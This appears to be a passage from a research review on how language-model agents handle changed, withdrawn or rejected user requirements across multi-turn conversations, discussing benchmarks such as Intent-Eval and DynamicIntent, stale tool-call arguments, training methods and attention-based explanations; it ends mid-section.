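StateForge marks which entries the user stated and which the agent derived, and drops a derived entry when the requirement behind it no longer applies. This seems important for tool-using agents, because much of what they derive comes from tool calls whose arguments later become out of date. However, Zhang and colleagues never disable this step by itself, so its contribution is unknown. Tao and colleagues make a related distinction in their agent's record, between facts that tools have returned and the agent's own judgments about the task.

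It is also uncertain whether the list itself is what helps, since an extra pass over the conversation may do as much good. In a second round of runs, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two kinds of recap that used as many model calls and as much text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences well within the margin of error.

An agent that relies on a poor tracker's wrong list apparently does worse than one that has to read the conversation for itself. In the same round, the agent scored 0.156 with an untrained two-billion-parameter tracker and 0.312 with an untrained four-billion-parameter one, both below the 0.367 it scored without a tracker in the earlier runs. With a nine-billion-parameter tracker it scored 0.399, statistically indistinguishable from its score with the full-sized model.

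### When the list is right

Replacing StateForge's list with the true one raised the mean score to 0.549 in the first round and to 0.551 in the second, where the gain over StateForge was 0.123. Tracking mistakes therefore lowered the score. But even with the true list, the score was still 0.229 below that for a single message, a larger gap than Tack and colleagues found with their oracle recap. This may be because the agent could still see the old conversation, as it could in their experiment.

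In the live environment, by contrast, restating the goal closed the gap completely. There, the user restated the goal, and the agent could still act on it with its tools, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A small model can correctly record that a requirement has been withdrawn and still follow it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write down the current and withdrawn formatting rules before each reply. For the kinds of rules that appeared in training, its record was exactly right on 92% of turns. Yet its replies followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training. Practice in following rules seems to have also made the model more likely to keep following withdrawn ones.

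The form of the list also mattered. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model an accurate list of the current rules, it followed 8.4% of the withdrawn ones. When they added the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, this rose to 33.3%. For a model of this size, it seems better to delete a withdrawn rule from the record than to keep it and mark it as withdrawn.

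Varshney and Yadav then trained the model on pairs of its own replies. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other didn't. The share of withdrawn rules the model followed fell to 4.2%, but the accuracy of its record of the rules also fell slightly, to 89%. The full training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions in a single message, from 72.5% to 66.0%.

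## Proposals the user rejects: Intent-Eval

The withdrawn requirements in IntentFlux were in effect for at least part of the conversation, but people also suggest changes and then decide against them. The hotel user might ask "What about the 19th?" and then say she would rather keep the 12th. Her goal hasn't changed, but the conversation now contains a date she never chose, and an agent that searches for the 19th has mistaken a rejected proposal for a new goal.

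Intent-Eval, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, tests this case. Its 414 tasks come from the set that Laban and colleagues had already split into pieces. They are 104 tool-call tasks (originally from BFCL), 100 programming tasks, 107 database queries and 103 math problems.

### One triangle, four conversations

In one of the tool-call tasks, the user wants the total area of three triangular gardens. Their bases are 10, 15 and 20 meters and their heights 5, 7 and 10 meters. The correct answer is a set of three calls, beginning with `calc_area_triangle(base=10, height=5)`. The user reveals the task piece by piece. Once the height is known, Chen and colleagues either let the conversation run on or insert two more user messages:

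| Conversation | Inserted messages | Correct height |
|---|---|---|
| No event | none | 5 |
| Clarification | two questions about the height | 5 |
| Rejected change | the user proposes a height of 6, then rejects it | 5 |
| Accepted change | the user proposes a height of 6, then accepts it | 6 |

The user then gives any remaining details, and the grader scores only the agent's last response. The other two calls are the same in all four conversations.

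The conversation with clarification is the turn-matched control that earlier tests lacked. It adds as many messages as a proposal does and reveals the requirements just as gradually, whereas the control in IntentFlux put the whole request into the first message. The user's questions are rather artificial. In a problem about a chef who buys onions, for example, the user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation and why it matters. The questions never mention a value, so only the proposal introduces a second number.

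Like IntentFlux's decoys, each proposed change has to affect the answer. For tool calls, Chen and colleagues checked that the reference answer for a height of 5 fails when the correct height is 6, and vice versa. They left out changes with wider effects, such as a new unit that would change what the other numbers mean. Intent-Eval therefore has no case like the hotel user's, where the check-out date had to move along with her arrival.

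Each task also comes in four single-message versions. One states the original task, and another states the revised task directly. The other two state the original task and add a proposal, which the user accepts in one version and rejects in the other. Eight models averaged 91.73% on the original tasks and 90.85% on the revised tasks when stated directly, so the revised tasks are barely harder. This also suggests that the models did not rely much on memorized public benchmark answers, because the revised tasks have new answers.

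Templates supply the clarifying questions, proposals and decisions. Qwen3.6-27B, also one of the models under test, writes most of the other user messages. Chen and colleagues inspected 2,317 messages that were meant to convey task details and judged that 98.6% did so correctly.

### Most of the loss comes before any proposal

The average fell from 91.73% when the task came in a single message to 55.43% when it was spread over several turns with no event. It dropped further, to 51.00% with clarification, 49.88% with an accepted change and 47.37% with a rejected one. Of the 44.36-point drop from the single message to the rejected change, spreading the task out accounts for 36.30 points, the extra conversation from clarification for 4.43 and the proposal itself for 3.63. An accepted change lowered the average only 1.12 points more than clarification did.

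Chen and colleagues also report losses of 8.06 points for a rejected change and 5.55 for an accepted one. These larger figures use the conversation with no event as the baseline, so they include the effect of two extra messages.

The effects vary greatly between kinds of task. Chen and colleagues don't report averages for each kind, but their results for individual models give the following percentages:

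| Tasks | Single message | No event | Clarification | Rejected change | Accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Programming | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| Mathematics | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 |

Models scored nine points lower in mathematics and seven points lower in database queries with a rejected change than with clarification. In programming, they scored slightly higher with a rejected change.

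Programming also accounts for most of the average drop in scores from extra talk, and nearly all of the programming drop comes from three models. With clarification, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 68% on these tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 58%, and Gemma 4 from 76% to 54%. Gemini scored 94% after a rejected change but only 44% after an accepted one. Such large swings probably have a specific cause, perhaps in how these models name or present the finished program, but Chen and colleagues don't identify one. On the other three kinds of task combined, clarification lowered scores by only about two points.

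The single-message versions give clearer evidence that a proposal can hurt performance, because they involve no extra turns. Adding a proposal and its rejection lowered the average by 7.52 points, to 84.21%. With an accepted proposal, the average was 85.11%, which is 5.74 points lower than when the revised task was stated directly. However, no version adds neutral text of similar length, so any digression at the end of a request may cause part of the loss. Single-message answers were also limited to 1,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 in a conversation, so a model that produced long reasoning about the proposal could have run out of tokens.

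Some of the wording is also ambiguous. In the onion problem, a chef bought four bags. In the proposal that follows, the chef bought two bags, and the user adds "Okay, let's do that." A model could reasonably read this as a second purchase and calculate the price of six bags.

### Tool calls

A rejected proposal lowers tool-call scores hardly more than the extra conversation does. The average falls from 45.6% to 41.5% with clarification, and both proposal conditions score within a point of 41.5%. In the triangle task, this would mean that a question about the height is about as likely to cause a mistake as a suggestion to change it to 6.

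The average hides opposite results for different models, though. Sonnet 5 solved 53 of the 104 tasks with no event, 47 with clarification, 54 with an accepted change and 56 with a rejected one. Gemini 3.7 Flash (Doshi, 2026) solved 39, 34, 41 and 43 under the same conditions. Differences of a few tasks could be chance, but neither model solved fewer tasks with a proposed change, accepted or rejected, than with no event.

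By contrast, Qwen3-8B solved 54 tasks with no event, 52 with clarification and 41 after a rejected change. Chen and colleagues also tested two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are not in the eight-model average. Those two models scored 13.5 and 11.5 points lower, respectively, after a rejected change than with clarification. GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost seven points lower in the same comparison, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

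The division between models is sharper in a single message. Adding a rejected proposal lowered the tool-call scores of Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 by 6 to 12.5 points. The scores of Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash did not change, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly.

*Dead text or binding clause?* reports a similar division between models when users withdraw coding requirements. The user asks for several extra helper functions and later withdraws one of those requests. Qwen3-8B still wrote the unwanted function in 1.1% of cases when the user had requested two helper functions, and in 40.3% when the user had requested eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 attempts each.

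None of this explains the low scores in the condition with no event. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models overall, had the highest tool-call score in that condition, at 55.8%, compared with 51.0% for Sonnet 5 and 37.5% for Gemini. It seems unlikely that Llama is better than both at following a conversation. The grading may be part of the reason, since the last response has to contain the full set of calls. An agent that has already written two of the triangle calls and adds only the third at the end would presumably fail, even though repeating calls that have already run would usually be wasteful.

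### Rejected values in wrong answers

Chen and colleagues suspect that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it were in effect, even after the user has rejected or replaced it. They call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion. For each task that a model solved with no event but failed after a proposal, they searched the final response for the value that should not apply, which is the proposed value if the user rejected the proposal and the original value if the user accepted it.

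Across ten models, the rejected value appeared in 446 of the 748 new errors after a rejection (59.63%). The replaced value appeared in 201 of the 649 new errors after an acceptance (30.97%). In one math problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, and the user proposed $0.90 but decided against it. GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90. In another problem, the user raised a car payment from 20% of a paycheck to 21%, but Sonnet 5 still used 20%.

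These examples fit Chen and colleagues' explanation, and the share of such errors after rejections is high. But an old value in a wrong answer does not by itself show why the model failed. The search covers the whole response, including explanations and code comments, so it would also count a response that includes "I kept the height at 5, not 6" and then makes an unrelated mistake. Chen and colleagues don't report how often rejected values appear in correct responses, which would show how common these harmless mentions are.

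The difference between the two rates also fits a simpler explanation, that models tend to use the most recently mentioned value. That value is wrong after a rejection but right after an acceptance. Neither explanation accounts for the 69% of new errors after an acceptance in which the old value doesn't appear.

Many of the new errors may also have nothing to do with the proposal. The published scores add up to 2,193 tasks solved by the ten models with no event and 1,790 after a rejected change, a net loss of 403. Since 748 tasks went from success to failure, 345 must have gone from failure to success. After accepted changes, 649 newly failed and 442 newly succeeded. Much of the difference between conversations is therefore ordinary variation between runs. The number of new errors after clarification would give a baseline, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

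In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar variation among coding agents. They took five changes from real software projects and wrote several histories for each, all leading to the same final requirements. One history stated the requirements once, while others repeated them, split them up, replaced an earlier requirement or cancelled a temporary one. The agent read the whole history before starting work, so it had no earlier code of its own to undo.

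The average success rate was 78.8% when the history stated the requirements once, 78.7% over the other four kinds of history, and 80.3% with cancelled requirements. Yet in 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the single statement, it failed with at least one of the other histories. Agents failed 19 times with plain repetition, 13 times with cancellation and 8 times with replacement. If we looked only at tasks an agent had already solved, even repetition would therefore seem harmful, although some of these failures are probably due to chance.

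A better test of the mentioned-as-in-effect account would vary only whether the conversation mentions the inactive content. Varshney and Yadav come close with their lists of formatting rules. Naming the withdrawn rules made a Llama-3.1-8B they had not trained follow more of them. On a second set of conversations with more kinds of rule, the share it followed also rose, from 14.8% to 38.0%. This strongly supports the account, at least for one small model. But in models they had trained to write the list themselves, leaving out the withdrawn rules made no clear difference.

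*Dead text or binding clause?* reports the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B followed a withdrawn requirement 13.5% of the time without a note, and 8.7% of the time when a one-sentence note recorded that the user had withdrawn it. With an irrelevant note of similar length, the rate was 14.0%, and with a note that stated what to do instead, it was 4.7%. So mentioning a withdrawn requirement again can help or harm a small model, and the wording probably matters.

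### More proposals and more talk

Chen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy falls further as the user rejects more proposals. Before giving the remaining details, the user either asks up to four rounds of clarifying questions or proposes and rejects up to four different changes to the same requirement. Each round adds two user messages, and the correct answer never changes. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 on the 372 tasks that had four distinct proposals.

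| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 47.58 | 43.95 | 41.53 | 40.12 | 39.45 |
| Rejected changes | 47.58 | 32.19 | 27.08 | 25.87 | 26.81 |

Scores drop by 20.77 points after four rejected changes and by 8.13 points after four rounds of clarification. Most of this 12.64-point gap is present after one round, when it is already 11.76 points. Later rejections therefore lower scores only slightly more than the same number of clarification rounds.

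None of these four models is among the strongest in Intent-Eval, and all four had trouble with rejected changes in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern for six other models, with especially large losses in mathematics.

To test whether the damage persists, Intent-Eval has the user accept or reject one change and then ask up to four rounds of clarifying questions. The same four models didn't recover as the conversation continued, and their accuracy fell further, from 31.40% to 28.68% after a rejection and from 40.88% to 37.38% after an acceptance. Both drops are smaller than the 8.13-point drop that four rounds of clarification caused without any proposal, so the extra conversation is enough to explain them.

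This matches the timing in *Dead text or binding clause?*, where Qwen3-8B followed the withdrawn requirement in 23.3% of cases immediately after the withdrawal, and the rate did not detectably rise over later turns. For small models, most of the harm seems to happen as soon as the user rejects or withdraws something.

### Training on the current task

Chen and colleagues then trained the same four models by self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher). The teacher receives the complete current task in a single message, while the student receives the whole conversation and generates the answer. Training brings the student's probabilities for each successive token closer to the teacher's. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) had already used this approach for requests spread over several turns. The new method also gives the teacher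 the revised task whenever the user accepts a change. Accuracy on tool calls rose by an average of 21.46 points. The gain was 24.8 points when no change was proposed, 19.2 after a rejected change and 17.8 after an accepted one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers also gained about 20 points overall. Most of the errors that training removed were therefore probably failures to combine a scattered request into one complete set of calls, rather than failures to follow a change. After accepted changes, however, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 48.1%, while self-distillation raised it to 62.7%. After rejected changes, fine-tuning reached 63.9% and self-distillation 57.9%, so fine-tuning may have partly taught the models to keep the original value whatever the user decided.

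## Overwritten argument values: DynamicIntent and controlled update tests

In Intent-Eval, an outdated number in a wrong response might come from an explanation or a code comment. Tool calls are easier to diagnose because every value belongs to a named argument. *IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced DynamicIntent, a benchmark with a measure that counts overwritten values that reappear in a call. The paper also introduced an agent that keeps each overwritten value on record and marks it as stale.

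### Conversations built from a graph of tools

The tools handle personal-assistant tasks such as alarms, calendars, messages, navigation and payments. To work out which tools can follow one another, Zhu and colleagues had several language models vote on each pair. They linked two tools if a majority agreed, in two rounds, that the second depends on the first one's output. For example, a restaurant search might link to navigation because it returns an address.

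A language model then follows a path through this graph. For each tool, it writes a user request and derives the correct call from that request. Another model simulates the server and makes up a plausible result, so no real tool runs. The correct calls and their arguments become the answer key for each turn.

The conversations vary in five ways:

- **Modification:** the user changes a value.
- **Interruption:** the user moves to a different task.
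- **Clarification:** the user leaves something out, so the agent should ask.
- **Accumulation:** the user adds further steps to the task.
- **Chaining:** one tool's result supplies the next tool's input.

Only some of the modifications test whether an agent can replace a value it has already used. In one type, the user asks for Beijing and corrects it to Shanghai in the same message, before the agent acts. Because modifications were scarce, Zhu and colleagues added a second type, in which the user changes her mind about something the agent has just created. Every argument value in these added cases has to appear word for word in the user's message or in the original call. This allows exact grading but rules out changes the agent has to infer, like the check-out date in the hotel example.

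### An alarm moved from 7:00 to 6:30

In a sample conversation, the user asks for an alarm at 7am tomorrow and wants Bluetooth turned on. The agent calls both tools, and the server confirms both actions. The user then asks for 6:30 instead. The expected call is

`alarm(time="06:30", repeat="once")`

The agent has to call the alarm tool again with the new time, keep the "once" setting and leave Bluetooth alone. The answer key lists 07:00 as a stale value.

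This call could equally be a request for a second alarm. The simulated server replied that it had updated the alarm, but a real phone might have added one at 6:30 and left the first in place, even though every argument was right. Checking the phone's final state would reveal the extra alarm, but DynamicIntent compares only the calls.

The simulated server also accepts some faulty calls. When an agent in training makes a call that isn't in the answer key, the server returns an error only if the tool doesn't exist or the agent has invented an argument. If the call leaves out a required argument, the server returns a normal result, so the agent learns nothing from the server about that mistake.

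### Five measures and three composites

Zhu and colleagues define five measures:

- **Joint goal accuracy (JGA)** is the share of turns on which the agent's calls match the answer key exactly, in tool names, argument names and values.
- **Stale context residual rate (SCRR)** measures how often the agent repeats an overwritten value. The answer key keeps a queue of expected values for each tool, and using one that the conversation has already moved past counts as a violation.
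- **Redundant and infinite-loop rate (RIR)** measures repeated calls across the conversation.
- **Dependency tool chain rate (DTCR)** gives partial credit for completing a series of linked calls.
- **Intent switch success rate (ISSR)** measures how often the agent drops an interrupted task and takes up the new one, according to a language-model judge.

If the agent in the example set the alarm for 07:00 again, it would fail on JGA and SCRR, and RIR would count a repeated call. If it said "done" without calling the tool, only JGA would record the error.

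The main results combine these measures into three scores:

$$\text{Cognitive} = \frac{\text{JGA} - \text{SCRR}}{2}, \quad \text{Behavioral} = 100 - \text{RIR}, \quad \text{Outcome} = \frac{\text{ISSR} + \text{DTCR}}{2}$$

The Cognitive score can't exceed 50, so a score of 36.5 is better than it looks. It means JGA is 73 percentage points higher than SCRR, but the two could be 75% and 2%, or 80% and 7%. Zhu and colleagues never report SCRR separately, even though it is the most direct measure of stale arguments in any of the tests so far. Their agent's JGA averages 76% across the three kinds of conversation for which it is published. As a rough guess, if that average held overall, SCRR would be about 3%, and most wrong calls would have a cause other than stale arguments.

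### The stale flag

Before each reply, the IACM-RL agent writes a summary of the conversation that includes the current goal, the last action, any open questions and the confirmed argument values. When the user changes a value, the agent keeps the old one in the summary and marks it as stale. After the user moves the alarm from 07:00 to 06:30, for example, the summary lists 06:30 as the current time and 07:00 as stale. StateForge, by contrast, deletes replaced requirements.

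Zhu and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for good outputs. The rewards closely follow the five measures and include a penalty for every stale value. All agents in the main comparison start from a Qwen3-8B model that Zhu and colleagues had already fine-tuned on DynamicIntent conversations. The table compares the IACM-RL agent with one that had reinforcement learning but wrote no summary. Scores are percentages, and the agent that wrote no summary is listed first.

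| Conversation | Measure | Familiar tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | JGA | 79.3 / 82.2 | – |
| Modification | JGA | 75.6 / 76.1 | 75.0 / 79.7 |
| Clarification | JGA | 67.7 / 69.8 | 66.7 / 70.9 |
| Interruption | ISSR | 97.0 / 97.6 | 96.3 / 97.0 |
| Accumulation | DTCR | 66.1 / 67.2 | 65.5 / 64.9 |
| Chaining | DTCR | 82.4 / 86.7 | 66.1 / 66.1 |

Without a summary, the agent scored less than four points lower on modifications than on simple conversations. The two sets aren't matched, but the small gap agrees with what Tack and colleagues found for revisions. They also found that task switches hurt performance, yet the agent scored high on interruptions. This may be because the judge that grades interruptions is more lenient than the exact matching used for modifications, and because the new task usually arrives in one message.

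With new tools, the summary raised the modification score by 4.7 points, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the stale flag. With familiar tools, the gain was only 0.5 points, less than the 2.9 points gained in simple conversations, where there was no change to track. If the flag were responsible for most of the improvement, we would expect the modification score to rise more than the score for simple conversations.

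There is also little evidence that the method prevents loops, because all nine agents had Behavioral scores of at least 98.3 out of 100 and so had almost no room to improve. In AgentChangeBench, up to 89% of GPT-4o's calls were redundant, although that benchmark defines redundancy differently.

### What the ablations leave open

Zhu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing the rewards for correct argument values and the penalty for stale ones to see how much they contributed. This cut the score on BFCL-V3, the version of the Berkeley leaderboard with multi-turn dialogues, from 63.3 to 47.5. The Cognitive score fell less, from 36.5 to 36.0 with familiar tools and from 36.3 to 33.1 with new ones.

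Another variant wrote its summary on the first turn and never updated it. Its Cognitive score with familiar tools rose to 38.7, the highest of any agent in the study. With new tools it was 35.1, slightly below the full system. So the Cognitive score, which is meant to reflect stale arguments, hardly depends on an up-to-date summary, presumably because the agent can still read the conversation. The frozen summary did much more harm in the longer retail conversations of τ²-bench, where success fell from 34.2% to 8.8%.

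Two further ablations removed training terms meant to improve the summary and to teach the model to manage without it. The Cognitive score with new tools dropped from 36.3 to 32.7 and 31.4. But Zhu and colleagues got 36.3, 34.3 and 32.4 when they repeated the full training with different random seeds, so chance could explain most of these drops. The main results use the best of the three runs. The three-run average, 34.3, is slightly below the 34.7 that two rival methods each reached.

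No variant deletes overwritten values instead of flagging them, so the effect of the flag itself is unknown.

Irrelevant talk lowered accuracy far more than changed values did. Zhu and colleagues inserted three messages of small talk into 500 sampled conversations. The share of correct tool calls fell from 81.8% to 34.1% for the agent without a summary, and from 83.2% to 50.7% for the IACM-RL agent, which had one. The summary helped, but the user's goal hadn't changed in this test. A fall this steep also suggests that the fine-tuned model had overfitted to conversations like those in its training data.

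### Transfer to BFCL-V3 and τ²-bench

The table gives the Cognitive score with new tools, the number of τ²-bench tasks solved (out of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks) and the BFCL-V3 score. The numbers of solved tasks are calculated from the published percentages. LLMLingua shortens the history by dropping predictable words, and MEM1 trains the agent to compress it.

| Agent | Cognitive, new tools | Airline | Retail | BFCL-V3 |
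|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 33.0 | 14 | 36 | 63.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no summary | 32.4 | 16 | 30 | 62.2 |
| LLMLingua | 31.2 | 14 | 44 | 62.2 |
| MEM1 | 34.7 | 19 | 27 | 61.9 |
| IACM-RL | 36.3 | 19 | 39 | 63.3 |

The method made practically no difference on BFCL-V3. On τ²-bench, the IACM-RL agent solved 58 of the 164 tasks, compared with 50 for the agent with only fine-tuning. LLMLingua, which doesn't track the user's goal, also solved 58. Both benchmarks were also somewhat familiar, since nearly half of the reinforcement-learning data came from them, though the official test items were left out.

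Zhu and colleagues also gave the summary to a Qwen3-8B model that had no reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate on the airline tasks from 24.5% to 32.3%. They report much larger gains in long conversations, such as from 8.6% to 39.7% for those of 15,000 to 30,000 characters. The overall gain is the fairer comparison, because the length of a conversation depends partly on how the agent behaves. Gains of 20 to 31 points in three of the four length groups are consistent with an overall gain of eight only if the two agents' conversations fell into different groups.

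### One variable, several values

DynamicIntent's conversations differ in too many ways to show why a model returns an old value. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues reduced the problem to updates to a single variable. A prompt might give x the value 7, then 4, then 9, with unrelated lines in between, and ask for the current value of x. Each prompt has a control of the same length in which x receives only one value.

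Qwen2.5-7B answered every control correctly. The table shows its results on 300 prompts for each number of old values.

| Old values | Correct answers | Errors returning an old value | Share of these returning the most recent old value | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 246 | 54 of 54 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 187 | 113 of 113 | 81% | 25% |
| 8 | 134 | 164 of 166 | 44% | 12.5% |

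Almost every error was an old value of the right variable. Longer prompts lowered accuracy, but only when they contained old values that could be confused with the current one. With two old values, accuracy fell from 91% on prompts of 20 lines to 70% on prompts of 80 lines.

The model usually returned the value just before the current one, although this tendency weakened as old values accumulated. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an earlier test of repeated updates. With few updates, errors came from just before the current value, but with many they came from much further back, and some answers had never appeared in the prompt. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which covers 39 models, instead reports that errors tend to come from the earliest values. It also reports that more than 97% of wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. The tests differ in design,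 so a stale argument may not always be the most recent old value.

Newer models handle plain overwriting well. With 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the current value in all 36 cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 34. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first.

Models have more trouble when each change depends on the previous ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software builds between 16 slots, then asked what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, with nine of its responses cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

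Guo and colleagues note that Opus's 13 wrong answers all named an earlier occupant of the slot. But with 16 items and so many moves, nearly every item has probably been in every slot, so a random guess would also name an earlier occupant. In one failure, Opus traced 210 moves backward correctly and then misread the order of a single move, which is a slip in a long calculation and very different from choosing 07:00 over 06:30.

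Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could act on updated requirements. In 24 booking and scheduling scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. Their other answers were incomplete or in the wrong format, and no model gave a readable answer that chose the wrong option.

### Mentioning the old value again

Guo and colleagues also wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user states and updates preferences for music, food and ways of learning. In half of them, the user later says that she is still thinking about an old preference. When this remark came near the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases, depending on where the other preferences appeared. When the model gave an old value in conversations with this remark, it was nearly always the one the user had mentioned there.

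A user who is still thinking about jazz may well have gone back to it, so part of this result comes from the wording. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing the remark. The table shows how often each model returned an old value in the 600 conversations that contained it.

| Remark near the question | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The user is still thinking about the old value | 84.8% | 19.0% |
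| The old value was an earlier choice and is no longer current | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text without the old value | 17.0% | 2.8% |

Most of the effect disappears once the user makes clear that the old value no longer applies. For Qwen, the remaining effect depends on where the clear remark appears. In a separate comparison that reordered the same messages, moving this remark from far from the question to just before it raised Qwen's old-value rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never returned an old value in either position. In a more varied set of conversations, the same move raised Qwen's rate by only six points and didn't raise Llama-3.1-8B's.

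This matters for the stale flag, which also repeats an old value while marking it as outdated. Varshney and Yadav saw an untrained small model follow more withdrawn rules when given a list of them. IACM-RL may avoid the problem because its training teaches the agent to use the flag, or because the summary goes in the system prompt, usually at the start of the input, far from the latest message. Zhu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

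In tool use, search results and the agent's own replies keep repeating old values. If repetition near the question matters as much as it did for Qwen, these repeated values could cause more stale arguments than the user's original message, though neither study measured this.

Models sometimes returned the value of a different preference, such as a diet when the question was about music. Qwen did this in 76 of the 1,200 conversations, compared with 589 in which it returned an old value. Both errors occurred at a rate of roughly 16% when the user had just updated another preference and hadn't repeated the old one. By contrast, all 31 of GPT-4o's errors in the test of position were values of another preference.

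### Inside the models

When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B returned an old value, the classifier Guo and colleagues used to read the models' internal states still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% and 82.2%, respectively. With shuffled labels, the figure was only 3% to 6%. The internal states still contained information about the current value, but this doesn't prove that the models could use it.

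Guo and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text as it writes. In their simplified model, each value in the text has an attention score, $s_c$ for the current value and $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ for the old ones, and the model copies a value with a probability that depends on its score:

$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

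Here $T$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. Suppose the exponential term is 4 for the current value and 1 for each old value. With two old values, the model picks the current one with probability $4/6$, or 67%. With eight, the probability falls to $4/12$, or 33%, even though the current value's score hasn't changed.

Several experiments support this account. For 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong, Guo and colleagues made a version it got right by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. They then copied states from the successful run into the failed one. States from the late layers restored 78% of the lost preference for the right answer on average, while those from the early and middle layers restored none. Shifting attention directly from old values to the current one raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%.

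That shift isn't a practical fix, because the program making it must already know the current value. A reminder stating the value before the question worked better for some models. Mistral-7B rose from 5.4% to 98.4% with the reminder and to 81.4% with the shift.

The evidence also varies between models. The share of Qwen's attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it failed than when it succeeded, but for Llama the difference was 1.2 points and could be zero. The most detailed tests used Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards. None of the internal measurements covers a leading commercial model or a tool call.

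Zhu and colleagues also blame attention, but they argue that a long history spreads it too thinly. Their evidence is a few pictures of attention in individual conversations. In the one-variable test, long control prompts without old values caused no errors, which suggests that stale answers come from competition between values. Thinly spread attention might still explain why small talk harmed the DynamicIntent agents so much.

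### Four kinds of wrong argument

Suppose a user sets an alarm for 7:00, then moves it to 6:45 and later to 6:30. She also has a meeting at 9:00. The table lists four wrong tool calls that an agent could make after the last change, with their likely causes.

| Call | Kind of error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| `alarm("06:45")` | Previous value | The agent missed the last change or copied its own latest call |
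| `alarm("07:00")` | Older value | Several old values compete, or something has brought 7:00 up again |
| `alarm("09:00")` | Value from another field | The agent confused two details |
| `alarm("06:30")`, after it has already made the change | Correct value in an unnecessary call | The agent lost track of what it has done |

DynamicIntent's SCRR counts the first two errors together. The third lowers only JGA, and the fourth shows up mainly as a repeated call. A test in which the user changes each value only once can't separate the first two errors, because the previous value is also the oldest. The one-variable test does separate them, and its results suggest that the error to expect is using the previous value when a user has changed her mind only once or twice.

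Zhang and colleagues saw the reverse of the third kind in IntentFlux, where agents put a new value in the wrong argument. The fourth kind also includes calls that pass the right value to the wrong tool. For example, if the phone has separate tools for creating and editing alarms, an agent that creates a new alarm for 6:30 has understood the user but still leaves the 7:00 alarm on.

Some wrong values fit none of these categories. A time that the user suggested and then rejected isn't an old value, because it was never in effect. An agent may also invent a time that appears nowhere in the conversation, an error that Zhu and colleagues penalize more heavily in training than using a stale value.

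The type of argument also affects which errors appear. On questions from ICF-Bench, a test of whether models disregard outdated information, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it answered freely or chose from a list. But 82.1% of its wrong free answers were old preferences, compared with 29.4% of its wrong choices from the list. Error counts for an argument that takes free text, such as a destination, may therefore not apply to one with fixed options. When an argument has only two options, such as Bluetooth on or off, every wrong value after a change is the old one.

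As with Yang's word limits, a match with an old value can be a coincidence. In one booking scenario, Guo and colleagues gave Gemini only the current requirements, and it chose an option that would have been best under an earlier version it had never seen. Running the same final request without the earlier values would show how often an agent makes the same mistake anyway.

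## Changes implied by other facts: STALE and tests of gradual change

In DynamicIntent, the user who wants an earlier alarm states the new time, "6:30". The hotel user who mentions that her sister is coming gives no number, so anyone who builds a test around such a remark has to justify inferring that the number of guests has changed from two to three.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's remark makes an earlier statement untrue without mentioning it. In the opening example, a user enjoys cycling to work and asks for gear. Months later, the user has broken a leg playing basketball and wants advice on recovering. An assistant that then plans the user's commute shouldn't suggest cycling.

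### Ruling out the old belief

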